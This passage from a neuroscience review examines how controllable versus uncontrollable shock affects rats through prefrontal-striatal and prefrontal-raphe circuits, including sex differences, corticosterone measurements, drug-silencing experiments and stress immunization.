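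Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, compared 8 males with 15 females that could end their shocks. The two sexes reached similar turning requirements and took about the same time to end each shock, so neither poor escape by the females nor shock duration can explain the difference in protection.

Males escaped without gaining protection only when researchers interfered with their brains. Females do so without interference, which makes them a strong test of the loop theory. If the goal-directed system provides the protection, females should be turning the wheel with the habit system, and pushing them back to the goal-directed system should protect them.

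McNulty, Fallon and colleagues tested both predictions in *Elevated prefrontal dopamine interferes with the stress-buffering properties of behavioral control* (2023). They measured Fos in the striatum of female rats and found the reverse of the male pattern. Escapable shock preferentially activated the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habit, rather than the dorsomedial striatum. When the researchers inactivated the habit system, the females shifted to the goal-directed system and control protected them.

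This result is harder to explain away than the loss of protection in males. Any injection that disturbs the brain might remove a benefit simply by making the animal worse off, but here shutting down one part of the striatum gave the females a benefit they otherwise lacked. The result also suggests that females have the circuit, since control protected them once they used it.

To find out why females rely on habit, McNulty and colleagues also measured norepinephrine and dopamine in the prelimbic cortex while rats turned the wheel. Amy Arnsten's laboratory had shown that too much of either transmitter in the prefrontal cortex impairs it and strengthens habits. Norepinephrine rose and stayed high in both sexes. Dopamine rose only briefly in males, returning to its starting level before the session ended, but in females it stayed high throughout the session and afterwards.

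To test whether the dopamine mattered, the researchers injected a drug that blocks D1 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, into the prelimbic cortex before the shocks. In these females, activity shifted from the dorsolateral to the dorsomedial striatum, and having control over the shocks protected them. So dopamine acting in the prefrontal cortex affects which part of the striatum is used to turn the wheel, and therefore whether escape protects the rat.

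The experiment does not show that dopamine explains the whole difference between the sexes, because blocking D1 receptors might help any stressed animal stay goal-directed, whatever would otherwise make it habitual. A companion experiment could prolong the dopamine rise in males and test whether they lose the protection. Fos accumulates over the session, so it cannot show when the females became habitual. They may have turned the wheel by habit from the first shocks, or started out goal-directed and switched as dopamine stayed high. If they switched, a short session might protect females where a long one does not.

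Baratta and colleagues suggest that the schedule may also contribute. They cite an experiment by Schoenberg and co-workers in which female rats working for sugar on an interval schedule began responding habitually sooner than males. They argue that the wheel task resembles an interval schedule, so a version closer to a ratio schedule might keep females goal-directed.

The task is like an interval schedule in that the rat cannot bring on more relief by turning the wheel between shocks, which come at irregular intervals whatever it does. But once a shock has started, the rat must complete a set amount of turning, and the faster it turns, the sooner the shock ends, as on a ratio schedule. It is therefore not obvious which change to the task would make a difference.

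The evidence also does not show that only males are capable of goal-directed control. Giovanniello and colleagues found that chronic stress pushed mice of both sexes towards habit. Their experiments used rewards and prolonged stress, whereas the wheel experiments involve a single session of shock. But if stress has the same effect in rats, males that have lived under chronic stress should also turn the wheel out of habit and go unprotected. The sexes would then differ in how easily stress makes them act out of habit.

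### Corticosterone in blood and brain

Levy and colleagues checked whether control leaves the stress-hormone response unchanged in females, as it does in males. They measured corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, in both sexes, with eight rats in each escape, yoked and unshocked group. A week later, all the rats, including the previously unshocked ones, received 100 inescapable shocks of five seconds each in a different apparatus. The table gives average blood corticosterone straight after each session, in micrograms per decilitre.

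| Rats and session | No shock in first session | Escapable shock in first session | Inescapable shock in first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, first session | 1.2 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Females, first session | 3.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Males, a week later | 28.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Females, a week later | 33.8 | 28.0 | 40.2 |

In the first session, control lowered corticosterone by about a quarter in females but made no difference in males. The female groups still differed four hours later. A direct statistical comparison confirmed that control affected the two sexes differently.

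A fall in blood corticosterone therefore does not go with protection in either sex. Control protects males even though their corticosterone does not fall, while females with control have less of the hormone but are not protected. Levy and colleagues did not test the rats' behaviour in this study, so the evidence that control does not protect females comes from the group's earlier experiments.

The results from the second session are less clear. Among males, only those that had received inescapable shock a week earlier produced more corticosterone than the others. Levy and colleagues report this sensitization in males only. The female averages differ by at least as much, but individual females varied so widely that the difference was not reliable. A direct comparison also showed no reliable difference between the sexes in how the earlier session had affected them. Eight females per group may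 have been too few to detect an effect.

In a separate group of females, Levy and colleagues measured corticosterone in the medial prefrontal cortex, both parts of the dorsal striatum and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. Shock raised it in all four regions, and control made no difference in any of them. With five to eight rats per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and it measured corticosterone only once, just after the session.

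The same laboratory had earlier found almost the reverse in males, where control lowered corticosterone in the prefrontal cortex but not in the blood. An enzyme that turns an inactive form of the hormone back into the active one may help explain the difference. In males, control prevented shock from raising levels of the enzyme in the prefrontal cortex. In females, levels were higher after escapable shock than after inescapable shock. Levy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the extra enzyme may have kept the hormone high in the females' prefrontal cortex even as less circulated in the blood.

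The fall in blood corticosterone raises a problem for the theory. If females turn the wheel out of habit, and the habit system does not register contingency, it is not clear why control should affect their hormones. Levy and colleagues speculate that a well-practised routine may itself lower the hormone, noting that repeated exercise and long training in avoiding shock can dampen later hormone responses.

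Another possibility is that females' brains register control, but the information never reaches the neurons that quiet the raphe. Inactivating the habit system in females and measuring their corticosterone could distinguish between the possibilities. If habit lowers corticosterone, the gap between escape and yoked females should close at the same time as control begins to protect them. The experiment should also record the stage of each female's reproductive cycle, which strongly affects corticosterone release.

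### Detection or mere involvement

These experiments are good evidence that control protects a rat only when the goal-directed circuit takes part. The claim that the circuit detects control is stronger. If it does, its activity should rise and fall with the contingency while the shocks, the movements and everything else stay the same. The Fos comparisons don't show this, because they are between rats with full control and rats with none, and Fos gives a single reading for the whole session.

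Losing protection after a region is removed also doesn't prove that the region detects control. The prelimbic cortex belongs to the loop and also sends the signal to the raphe, so silencing it would remove protection even if another region detected control. Kim likewise treats detecting control and suppressing the stress response as potentially separate functions of the prefrontal cortex. Blocking the dorsomedial striatum is more informative, because the injection is away from the cortical neurons that quiet the raphe.

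The dorsomedial striatum links signals, as well as acts, with outcomes. Corbit and Janak (2010), in *Posterior dorsomedial striatum is critical for both selective instrumental and Pavlovian reward learning*, inactivated parts of the dorsal striatum with drugs and found that its rear dorsomedial part is necessary for learning both which act brings a reward and which signal predicts one.

An escape rat can predict the end of the shock as well as control it, because it always feels the wheel reach the end of its turn just before relief. Its yoked partner feels nothing that reliably comes before relief. A brain region that learns about signals could respond to this difference without computing whether the rat's act caused the relief. Giving yoked rats a tone just before each shock ends would help separate the effects of prediction and control. If the tone activated the dorsomedial striatum and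 kept the raphe quiet, prediction without control would be enough to produce those effects.

The best evidence that the loop computes contingency comes from experiments with food. In these, the prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum support acts that meet both tests of goal-directed learning: animals stop performing them when the outcome loses its value, and also when it no longer depends on the act. Extending this to shock is an argument by analogy. In the escape experiments, researchers inferred which system a rat was using from which part of the striatum was active or was needed for the act's benefits. They did not devalue the outcome or degrade the contingency.

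Nearly all the direct evidence on shock also comes from Maier's laboratory. Amat, McNulty and Levy published with Maier, Kim worked in his laboratory, and Maier and Baratta wrote the review of the findings. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso also name the prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum as regions that detect control, and add the hippocampus, but their paper is a review. Giovanniello and colleagues independently support the striatum's role in linking acts with outcomes, but they studied rewards.

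Degrading the contingency between turning the wheel and the end of shock would directly test whether the loop detects control. The experimenter could let some of the escape rats' shocks end on their own, at a rate that varies between groups. Turning the wheel would still end shocks as reliably, but the contingency would fall as more shocks ended without it. Each rat would need a yoked partner, because shocks that end on their own also make the session milder. If the loop detects control, activity in the dorsomedial striatum and in the prelimbic neurons that project to the raphe should fall with the contingency, and serotonin should rise towards the yoked rats' level. If the loop only needs the rat to turn the wheel and get relief, the number of shocks that end on their own should make little difference.

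## How detected control suppresses the passive response

The loop that detects control can protect a rat only if its output reaches the raphe. Maier's group traced the fibres that could carry this output, then used drugs to silence or excite the prefrontal cortex while rats received shocks. Silencing the cortex made rats with control as passive the next day as rats without it, and exciting the cortex protected rats that had no control. These two results are a large part of why Maier and Seligman say the 1967 theory had it backwards.

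### From the prelimbic cortex to the raphe

The fibres start from pyramidal neurons in layer V, a deep layer of the cortex, and release glutamate, which excites the cells it reaches. Baratta and colleagues explain that the fibres preferentially contact inhibitory neurons inside the raphe. These neurons release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, onto nearby serotonin cells. Activity in the prelimbic cortex therefore quiets the serotonin cells.

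Recordings from anaesthetized rats mostly support this account. Electrical stimulation of the ventral part of the medial prefrontal cortex inhibited 49 of 56 serotonin neurons, for a fifth of a second on average. Eight of the 56 were briefly excited first, so some prefrontal fibres may excite serotonin cells directly. This excitation can still lead to inhibition, because the serotonin these cells release acts on inhibitory autoreceptors, both their own and those of other serotonin cells.

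The invented model of desensitization can include this pathway. In that model, serotonin release was r = D / (1 + b), where D is the excitation of the raphe and b the strength of feedback through the autoreceptors. If C is the inhibition that the cortex adds, then:

r = (D − C) / (1 + b)

Suppose D is 8 and b is 3 in every rat, and control raises C from 0 to 6. Release is then 2 in a yoked rat and 0.5 in a rat that can end the shock, although both receive the same excitation. If an experimenter silences the cortex, C is 0 in both rats, so release should rise from 0.5 to 2 in the rat with control and stay at 2 in the yoked rat.

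### The neurons that respond to control

Baratta, Zarza and colleagues (2009), in *Selective activation of dorsal raphe nucleus-projecting neurons in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex*, tested whether control activates the neurons at the start of this pathway. They injected a fluorescent tracer into the middle and rear of the raphe, and it travelled back along the fibres to mark the layer V cells they came from. The rats later received escapable shock, yoked inescapable shock or no shock. Escapable shock produced more Fos in the marked cells than inescapable shock did, specifically in the prelimbic cortex.

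When Dolzani and colleagues applied the same method to the habenula, they found no such difference between escape and yoked rats. Together, the two studies suggest that control adds inhibition from the cortex without changing excitation from the habenula. But the escape rats in the tracer study spent the session turning a wheel, so some of the marked cells may have responded to the movement, a common problem with Fos comparisons.

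Maier's group called this region the "ventral medial prefrontal cortex" or "ventromedial prefrontal cortex" in early papers, and usually the "prelimbic cortex" in later ones. The older terms cover both the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex below it, and the group aimed its drug injections at the border between them.

The prelimbic and infralimbic cortex probably do different things. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso link the prelimbic cortex to goal-directed learning and the infralimbic cortex to habitual reward seeking. Baratta and colleagues report that the infralimbic cortex reduces fear through the amygdala, and that control no longer reduces fear when the infralimbic cortex is silent. So the drug experiments show that the combined region matters, but the evidence for the prelimbic cortex specifically comes mainly from the Fos counts and from research on learning with food.

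### Silencing the cortex in rats with control

José Amat and colleagues in Maier's laboratory published the silencing experiment in 2005. They used muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons by activating GABA receptors. Some rats could end their shocks, some received the same shocks but could not end them, and some received none.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006), used 50 nanograms of muscimol in half a microlitre of fluid on each side of the brain. Most of the muscimol groups received it an hour before the shocks.

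The 2006 paper also describes the laboratory's shuttlebox test. In the first five trials, a rat can end the shock by crossing the box once. In the next 25, it has to cross and come back, and the shock ends after 30 seconds if it fails. Earlier inescapable shock impairs escape on these double crossings. The rats' "passivity" in this laboratory is therefore mostly trouble with a fairly demanding response, whereas the dogs of 1967 failed to make a single jump over a barrier.

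Baratta and colleagues report that in the 2005 experiment, silencing the cortex with muscimol left wheel-turning intact but removed the benefit of control. Serotonin in the raphe normally almost triples at the start of a session, then falls back only in rats that can end the shocks. Serotonin stayed high in escape rats given muscimol, and the next day they did badly in the shuttlebox and froze more after a shock, all as in yoked rats. Muscimol made no difference to yoked or unshocked rats.

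As the model predicts, serotonin rose where the cortex had been holding it down and stayed the same where the cortex had not. Maier was already calling control "the active ingredient" in *Rat Brain's Executive Hub Quells Alarm Center if Stress is Controllable* (2005), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work. He and Seligman published their full revision of the theory 11 years later.

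Maier's laboratory later repeated the silencing with a different measure, the time an adult rat spends investigating a juvenile. The dose was 500 nanograms on each side, ten times that of the 2006 study, and the four groups had 8 to 10 rats each. Neither escapable shock alone nor muscimol alone reduced social investigation a day later, but rats that received both explored the juvenile less than any other group (p < 0.01). They had also learned to use the wheel well, ending most shocks within five seconds. The larger dose may have spread further through the cortex, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the exact location, but it shows that the result does not depend on the shuttlebox.

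### Exciting the cortex in rats without control

If the signal from the cortex protects a rat, then producing that signal artificially should protect a rat that has no control. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Activation of the ventral medial prefrontal cortex during an uncontrollable stressor* using picrotoxin, a drug that makes neurons more active by blocking the channels through which GABA inhibits them.

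Rats that received inescapable shock without picrotoxin showed the usual strong raphe activity and later escaped poorly. Rats given picrotoxin before the same shocks had a much weaker raphe response and escaped well in the shuttlebox. The drug also protected them against the effects of a later session of inescapable shock. Picrotoxin changed nothing in rats that could end their shocks, presumably because the cortex was already sending the signal.

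The laboratory also repeated this experiment with the social test, using 100 nanograms of picrotoxin on each side and ten rats per group. The rats were shocked in a plastic tube, and each shock lasted five seconds to approximate what yoked rats receive. Shocked rats without picrotoxin investigated the juvenile less than unshocked rats did, and picrotoxin completely prevented this reduction.

The table combines the results of the two kinds of experiment.

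| Could the rat end its shocks? | State of the prefrontal cortex | Raphe and later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Normal | Serotonin rises briefly, later behaviour is normal |
| Yes | Silenced with muscimol | Serotonin stays high, rat escapes poorly and is more fearful |
| Yes | Excited with picrotoxin | No change from escapable shock alone |
| No | Normal | Serotonin stays high, rat escapes poorly and is more fearful |
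| No | Silenced with muscimol | No change from inescapable shock alone |
| No | Excited with picrotoxin | Weaker raphe response, rat later escapes well |
| No shock | Silenced with muscimol | Normal behaviour |

Among the shocked rats, control made a difference only when the experimenters neither silenced nor excited the cortex. When they silenced it, rats with control did as badly as rats without control. When they excited it, both groups did well.

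However, both drugs affect every kind of neuron near the injection site, including those that project to the amygdala, the striatum and the habenula. The experiments show that something in this region protects the rat, and serotonin measurements suggest that it works through the raphe. But the experiments do not isolate the fibres to the raphe.

### Evidence from other laboratories

*Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, a review by researchers outside Maier's group, accepts the pathway for male rodents, but its account rests on Maier's experiments. Independent data come from Karl Deisseroth's group at Stanford. In *A prefrontal cortex–brainstem neuronal projection that controls response to behavioural challenge*, Warden, Selimbeyoglu and colleagues (2012) put rats in a tank of water with no way out and counted their kicks using a magnet on one hind paw and a coil around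 the tank.

The researchers first recorded from 160 prefrontal neurons in 11 rats. Seventy fired at different rates during swimming and floating, and 51 of those fired more during swimming. Movement alone did not explain all of these differences. For example, one neuron was highly active while the rat sat almost still in its cage, but fell silent when the rat floated in the tank. On average, firing changed before the rat began to swim.

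Warden and colleagues then made the excitatory neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex sensitive to light. Shining light on the cortex for two minutes at a time did not change swimming in 10 rats. Shining it on the neurons' fibres where they enter the raphe made most of 16 rats kick faster while the light was on, whereas 12 control rats showed no reliable change. The same stimulation did not make rats move more in an open arena. Blocking glutamate receptors in the raphe removed the effect, so it depended on connections within the raphe, not on side branches to other regions. Inhibiting the fibres made rats swim less.

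This supports the idea that the pathway favours active coping, and is more precise evidence than the drug experiments. It does not test control, because no rat could escape from the tank. It also doesn't show that the fibres quiet serotonin cells. When Warden and colleagues directly stimulated raphe cells, some of which release serotonin and others GABA, the rats again kicked faster, though they also moved more in the open arena. The glutamate blockers can't show this either, because they would stop the fibres from exciting either kind of cell. Warden and colleagues think the two kinds of stimulation probably activated different networks in the raphe.

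The results of Warden and colleagues also conflict with the picrotoxin experiment. Stimulating all the excitatory neurons of the prefrontal cortex together had no effect on swimming, perhaps because some of them work against others. Stimulating only those that project to the lateral habenula, for example, reduced swimming. Yet picrotoxin, which should excite all the excitatory neurons, protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock. Warden and colleagues measured immediate swimming, while the picrotoxin experiment measured behaviour a day after shock. A drug that acts throughout a session may also change the balance between neurons differently from two minutes of light.

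Evidence from hamsters fits Maier's account better. When dominant hamsters are defeated by another hamster, more of their prefrontal neurons that project to the raphe become active than in other animals, and greater activity in these neurons goes with more proactive behaviour during the fight. But the experimenters did not control whether a hamster could end its defeat, so other differences between dominant hamsters and the rest may explain the result.

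A study of chronically stressed rats suggests that prefrontal stimulation increases serotonin release, whereas Maier's account predicts a decrease. *Electrical stimulation alleviates depressive-like behaviors of rats* reports that high-frequency stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increased Fos in the dorsal raphe. It also made serotonin cells stain more faintly, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were releasing serotonin. Part of the extra Fos could be in the inhibitory cells, as Maier's account would predict, but the paper's images also show Fos in serotonin cells. Staining is an indirect measure, since cells that make less serotonin would also look paler. Maier's group sampled serotonin directly during shock, which is better evidence for that situation. Independent work still supports the claim that prefrontal input to the raphe can make animals cope more actively,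 but the evidence conflicts on whether serotonin falls when this happens.

### A reply on behalf of the 1967 theory

The 1967 theory can accommodate every result in the table. It holds that a dog becomes passive because it learns that its efforts are useless, not merely because it lacks control. A mistaken belief in its own helplessness should therefore do as much harm as a correct one. Muscimol may have kept the escape rats from registering that the wheel worked, so they could have learned that their efforts were useless, as the yoked rats did.

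This reply does not explain why muscimol made no difference to yoked rats. An animal must make the same comparison of probabilities to learn that a contingency is 0 as to learn that it is 0.97. If rats make this comparison in the region that muscimol silenced, then silenced yoked rats could not have learned that they had no control. The 1967 theory therefore predicts that they would be protected from passivity, but they became as passive as other yoked rats.

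This null result could hide a difference, because yoked rats might already do so badly that no drug could make them worse. The experiment therefore cannot exclude some weak prefrontal restraint in animals without control. But the 1967 theory predicts that silencing should make them do better, and they had plenty of room to improve.

A defender of the 1967 theory could place the comparison in a region that muscimol did not reach, but only by giving up the theory's central claim. That region was also working in the escape rats, whose turns of the wheel reliably ended the shock, so it should have detected a high contingency and kept them from becoming helpless. To explain why they became passive, the defender has to assume that the region responds to every shock as uncontrollable until a signal from the prefrontal cortex overrides that response. Passivity would then result from a missing signal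 and not, as the theory claims, from evidence that acts are useless. This is close to the default that Maier and Seligman propose.

Muscimol may instead have blocked only the signal to the raphe and left the detection of control intact. If so, the escape rats detected that the wheel worked and became passive anyway, which is even harder to explain with the 1967 theory.

A looser version of the theory fits the silencing experiment better. In this version, each shock slightly lowers a rat's expectation of success, whatever the rat does, and only a signal from the prefrontal cortex raises it again. Rats with that region silenced would lose the expectation with or without control, as observed, so the experiment cannot distinguish this loss from an unlearned default. The main evidence against this version is that activating the raphe with a drug, without any shock, produced the same later behaviour.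 This expectation is also not the knowledge that Seligman and Maier described, because it falls whether or not the rat's actions affect the shocks.

Muscimol did not impair the unshocked rats a day later, so neither the injection nor a lasting effect of the drug explains why the escape rats failed. Both theories predict that the unshocked rats would be unimpaired.

The picrotoxin experiment is easier to reconcile with the 1967 theory. Those rats had no control, so under the theory they should have learned this and become passive. But picrotoxin might have given them a false sense of control, which would make their good performance consistent with the theory. A drug that acts for the whole session, whatever the rat is doing, seems unlikely to make any one act appear effective, but it might produce a vaguer expectation that things will turn out well. Picrotoxin could also have directly activated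 the neurons that project to the raphe, without changing what the rats expected.

The rats' behaviour during the shocks could help decide between these possibilities. The yoked dogs of 1967 could press their panels and typically gave up after about 30 shocks. An experimenter could similarly let yoked rats turn their wheels without affecting the shock. If picrotoxin creates a sense of control, rats given it should keep turning the wheel longer than yoked rats normally do. If it only drives the pathway to the raphe, they should give up at the usual rate but still escape normally the next day.

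## What an experience of control leaves behind

A rat that can end its shocks escapes normally the next day. If it receives inescapable shocks a week later, it escapes normally after those too. Seligman and Maier found this protection in dogs in 1967 and called it immunization. In male rats, Maier's laboratory has traced it to the pathway from the prelimbic cortex to the raphe. After one session with control, this pathway responds even to inescapable shock.

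### Immunization in dogs and rats

Seligman and Maier reasoned that dogs would not readily learn that shock was beyond their control if they had first learned to end it. They let dogs escape shock in the shuttlebox, gave them inescapable shock in the harness, and then returned them to the shuttlebox. The dogs did not become passive. But the training and the test took place in the same box, so the dogs may only have remembered that jumping the barrier worked there.

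The rat experiments remove this ambiguity. In the 2006 experiments by Amat and colleagues, a rat first has a session with the wheel. A week later it receives inescapable shock in a plastic tube, and the next day it takes the shuttlebox test. Turning a wheel doesn't teach a rat to cross a shuttlebox, yet these rats escaped about as well as rats that had received no tail shock. Rats whose first session had also been inescapable escaped badly. On average they did worse than rats with only one inescapable session, though that difference was not reliable. So the protection comes from having had control, not from earlier shock by itself.

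The protection extends to other kinds of stress. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment on social defeat, in which another animal attacks the rat and makes it submit. Defeat normally causes a large rise in raphe serotonin and impairs escape in the shuttlebox, much as inescapable shock does. Rats that had controlled their shocks a week earlier showed neither effect. The shocks and the defeat took place on different floors of the building, with different experimenters, so little about the defeat could have reminded the rats of controlling the shocks.

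In the longest test, rats received escapable shock as adolescents, at 35 days old. Inescapable shock 56 days later, in adulthood, did not have its usual effects on their behaviour or brains. The protection thus lasts far longer than the passivity that follows inescapable shock. The 1967 theory would lead us to expect inescapable shock to have the more lasting effect. Rats may still learn something from inescapable shock as well.

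### Why the raphe stays quiet

In their tracer study, Maier's group also found that inescapable shock activated the prefrontal neurons that project to the raphe only in rats that had controlled their shocks a week earlier.

Amat and colleagues measured how an earlier experience of control affects the raphe's response to later shock. On the first day, rats received escapable shock, inescapable shock or none. A week later, all of them received 100 inescapable shocks while a probe sampled serotonin in the raphe, with seven or eight rats in each group. Serotonin rose steeply and stayed high in the rats with no earlier shock and in those with earlier inescapable shock. In the rats that had once had control, it rose only as much as it had during escapable shock in one of the laboratory's earlier studies. Fewer of these rats' serotonin neurons contained Fos.

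In the invented model of the raphe, the earlier experience changes C, the inhibition from the cortex. A rat that had control a week ago has C = 6 even though it has none now, so its release is 0.5 instead of 2.

Amat and colleagues suggest that this amounts to "something like an 'illusion of control'". The rats may expect their actions to work, an idea developed in formal models of perceived control. But the cortex could also have come to respond more readily to any shock, without the rats expecting anything, and measuring serotonin does not show which explanation is correct.

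The researchers injected drugs at different points in the procedure to find out when the rat needs its prefrontal cortex. They used muscimol to silence the cortex and anisomycin to stop its cells from making new proteins, which lasting memories usually require. Every group in the table received escapable shock on day 1, inescapable shock on day 8 and the shuttlebox test on day 9.

| Drug in the prefrontal cortex | Time of injection | Protection in the shuttlebox |
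|---|---|---|
| Muscimol | Before the escapable shock | Lost |
| Muscimol | Right after the escapable shock | Kept |
| Muscimol | Before the inescapable shock | Lost |
| Muscimol | Before both shock sessions | Lost |
| Muscimol | Before the shuttlebox test | Kept |
| Anisomycin | Before the escapable shock | Lost |
| Anisomycin | Right after the escapable shock | Reduced |
| Anisomycin | Before the inescapable shock | Kept |

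The most revealing of these tests silenced the cortex before the inescapable shock. Those rats had learned to turn the wheel with a working cortex and had a week to store the experience, but they could not use it without the cortex. Silencing the cortex before the shuttlebox test had no such effect, which fits the account of how the raphe becomes oversensitive. If the cortex restrained the raphe on day 8, the autoreceptors kept their normal sensitivity, and the raphe did not need restraining on day 9.

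Animals sometimes recall what they learned under a drug only when they are under the same drug again. This could explain why muscimol on one of the two shock days removed the protection, but not why muscimol on both days did. The effect also depended on the injection site. The protection survived in eight rats that received muscimol two millimetres in front of the usual site or behind it.

### How the cortex stores the experience

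Anisomycin can also depress neurons, but it did not act like muscimol, as it should have if it worked simply by quieting the cortex. Anisomycin left the protection intact when given before the inescapable shock, whereas muscimol abolished it. Anisomycin weakened the protection when given right after the escapable shock, whereas muscimol had no effect. We would expect this pattern if the cortex has to make new proteins during and shortly after the experience of control but only has to be active when the rat draws on that experience later. The rats given anisomycin lost only the later benefit. They turned the wheel normally, and Baratta and colleagues report that control still protected them against the shocks they were receiving at the time.

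Protein synthesis is a late step in forming a memory. In *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex*, Christianson, Flyer-Adams and colleagues (2014) examined two earlier steps. When glutamate opens a neuron's NMDA receptors, calcium enters the cell and can switch on the enzyme ERK, a MAP kinase that helps start protein synthesis. The researchers interfered with either the NMDA receptors or ERK just before escapable shock, and tested the rats after inescapable shock a week later.

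Injecting the NMDA blocker AP5 into the prelimbic cortex removed the protection completely. The rats explored a juvenile less in the social test and escaped poorly in the shuttlebox. In the infralimbic cortex, AP5 removed the protection on the social test but not in the shuttlebox. U0126, a drug that blocks ERK activation, removed the protection on the social test in the prelimbic cortex (13 rats) but had no effect in the infralimbic cortex (6 rats).

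These results are more direct evidence of the prelimbic cortex's involvement than the earlier injections, which straddled the border between the two regions. The infralimbic result with AP5 is harder to interpret. Christianson and colleagues acknowledge that the drug may have seeped up along the injection tube into the prelimbic cortex, and the review *A Focus on the Functions of Area 25* concludes that the infralimbic cortex's part in immunization "remains less clear".

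Christianson and colleagues also measured active ERK directly. After 25 shocks, rats with control had more prelimbic cells containing it than rats without control. Rats master the wheel within 15 to 20 shocks, so the difference appears at about the time they could have registered that turning it works. By the end of 100 shocks, however, rats without control also had more such cells than unshocked rats. Active ERK is therefore a sign of control early in the session but a poor one later.

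AP5 and U0126 were both present during the escapable shock, so they might have kept the rats from detecting control. The anisomycin result is better evidence for a separate storage step, because control still protected those rats at the time.

Varela, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Control over stress, but not stress per se*, looked for a physical trace of the experience by recording from single pyramidal neurons in slices of prelimbic cortex taken about two hours after the shocks. Neurons from rats with control fired larger spikes, averaging 103 millivolts, compared with 95 in unshocked rats and 93 in rats without control. A spike also leaves a neuron slightly depolarized for a moment, which makes another spike more likely. This after-effect was about 80 per cent larger in rats with control than in unshocked rats. It was also larger than in rats without control, but that difference was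 not reliable. Using a companion simulation, Varela, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Control over stress induces plasticity of individual prefrontal cortical neurons*, traced the change to the channels that let sodium and calcium into the cell.

Neurons from rats with control produced stronger spikes with a greater after-effect, but they did not start firing more easily. The voltage at which a neuron fired was the same in all three groups, and so, within measurement error, was the current needed to make it fire. The usual summary of these recordings, "raised excitability", therefore needs some qualification. The recordings also don't show whether the change lasts a week, let alone 56 days. Baratta and colleagues estimate that perhaps 5 per cent of the output neurons in this layer project to the raphe, so most of the recorded cells probably belonged to other pathways.

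This last point may matter a lot, because greater prefrontal activity does not always go with resilience. Among mice that had received inescapable shock, the helpless ones had stronger excitatory connections onto medial prefrontal neurons, and artificially raising these neurons' activity made resilient mice helpless. The protection probably depends on which prefrontal neurons change rather than on how active the whole region is.

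### Does the cortex need a stressor?

Amat and colleagues found that giving rats picrotoxin during inescapable shock also protects them in a later session. They then used the drug to excite the cortex in rats that received no shock. When these rats later received inescapable shock, they were as vulnerable as any others. Baratta and colleagues conclude that the cortex has to be active during a stressor for immunization to occur. They draw the lesson that a person who experiences only pleasant events may not become immunized against adversity.

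Work on monkeys casts doubt on this lesson. According to the review *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, young monkeys that controlled when they received rewards later coped more actively with stress. Monkeys that received rewards regardless of what they did were more anxious and explored less in new situations. The early experience involved no stressor. The monkey and rat studies differ in species and in the kind of experience, and picrotoxin is a crude substitute for control, since it excites the cortex without giving the animal anything to learn. The picrotoxin result shows that prefrontal activity alone does not immunize a rat, but it leaves open whether control over rewards can.

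Ketamine complicates the findings in rats because it appears to protect them without an experience of control. The anaesthetic relieves depression quickly, and one dose can help for several weeks. Most animal studies had given it after inescapable shock, shortly before the test, to see whether it would reverse the damage. Maier's laboratory gave it before the shock. Baratta and colleagues report that a single dose blocked the behavioural effects of inescapable shock one month later, along with the usual activation of the raphe. They attribute this to the drug activating and durably changing the prelimbic neurons that project to the raphe.

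If so, ketamine immunizes rats without a stressor, and the rule that activity must coincide with stress does not always hold. Baratta and colleagues state the rule and report the ketamine result without reconciling them. Perhaps ketamine directly produces the lasting change that picrotoxin can produce only when combined with shock.

Ketamine and AP5 both block NMDA receptors, but only AP5 prevents immunization. The most likely reason is that AP5 acted only where the researchers injected it, on the neurons that had to change, while ketamine reaches the whole brain and ends up exciting those neurons. Ketamine has many other effects, so its protection is weaker evidence about control than the muscimol and anisomycin experiments.

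Control over shock does not immunize female rats as it does males, nor does it protect them at the time. But ketamine makes females resilient, and a 2018 experiment from the same laboratory blocked this effect by inhibiting a descending prefrontal pathway. Females therefore seem to have a pathway that can change but does not change when they escape shock by turning a wheel.

### Persistence and winning

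In two experiments, animals that had earlier been able to control shock behaved differently from animals that had never received shock, so control did more than cancel the effects of shock.

First, in the 1967 experiment, dogs that had earlier escaped shock in the shuttlebox pressed the panel more during inescapable shock in the harness than dogs with no earlier shock. They had learned to escape by jumping a barrier, so they were not repeating a practised act. They seem to have learned more generally that trying is worthwhile, which led them to waste effort in the harness, where the panel did nothing.

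The second experiment used a test of social dominance in which three or four rats in a cage with a cold floor compete for a warm spot that fits only one of them. Baratta and colleagues chose this test because the mediodorsal thalamus and the prelimbic cortex, both part of the proposed loop for detecting control, also affect social rank. Zhou and co-workers had shown that activating the thalamic input to the prelimbic cortex raises an animal's rank, and that inhibiting this input lowers it. They thought activation raised rank by making the animal try harder and for longer, not by making it more aggressive.

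A week after escapable, inescapable or no shock, the rats that had been able to stop the shock held the warm spot longer and pushed back more often than the others. Rats given inescapable shock held it about as long as unshocked rats, so the difference came from a gain in the rats with control. Added strength from turning the wheel does not seem to explain this gain. When the researchers inhibited the prelimbic cortex during escapable shock, the rats turned the wheel just as well but later won the warm spot no more than the other rats.

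Inhibition of the raphe does not obviously explain this result, because the unshocked rats had no oversensitive raphe to hold them back. Repeated winning strengthens connections in the prelimbic cortex and makes an animal more likely to win again, and Baratta and colleagues propose that control strengthens the same circuits. On this view, a rat that pushes a rival away and a rat that turns the wheel both learn that effort works. The experiment does not show whether the rats with control learned this or were just less afraid of their rivals. The laboratory has presented it only as a conference abstract.

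### How far the effects reach, and who has found them

Earlier control protects against only some effects of stress. Rats that have had it show less conditioned fear, lose that fear faster and do not regain it. Christianson and colleagues add that earlier control also reduces the effects of stress on forced swimming and drug seeking. But it does not change the reaction to a predator's smell, which the medial prefrontal cortex does not regulate. If immunization works by strengthening prefrontal output, it should protect only the behaviours that this output governs, and the known results mostly fit this prediction.

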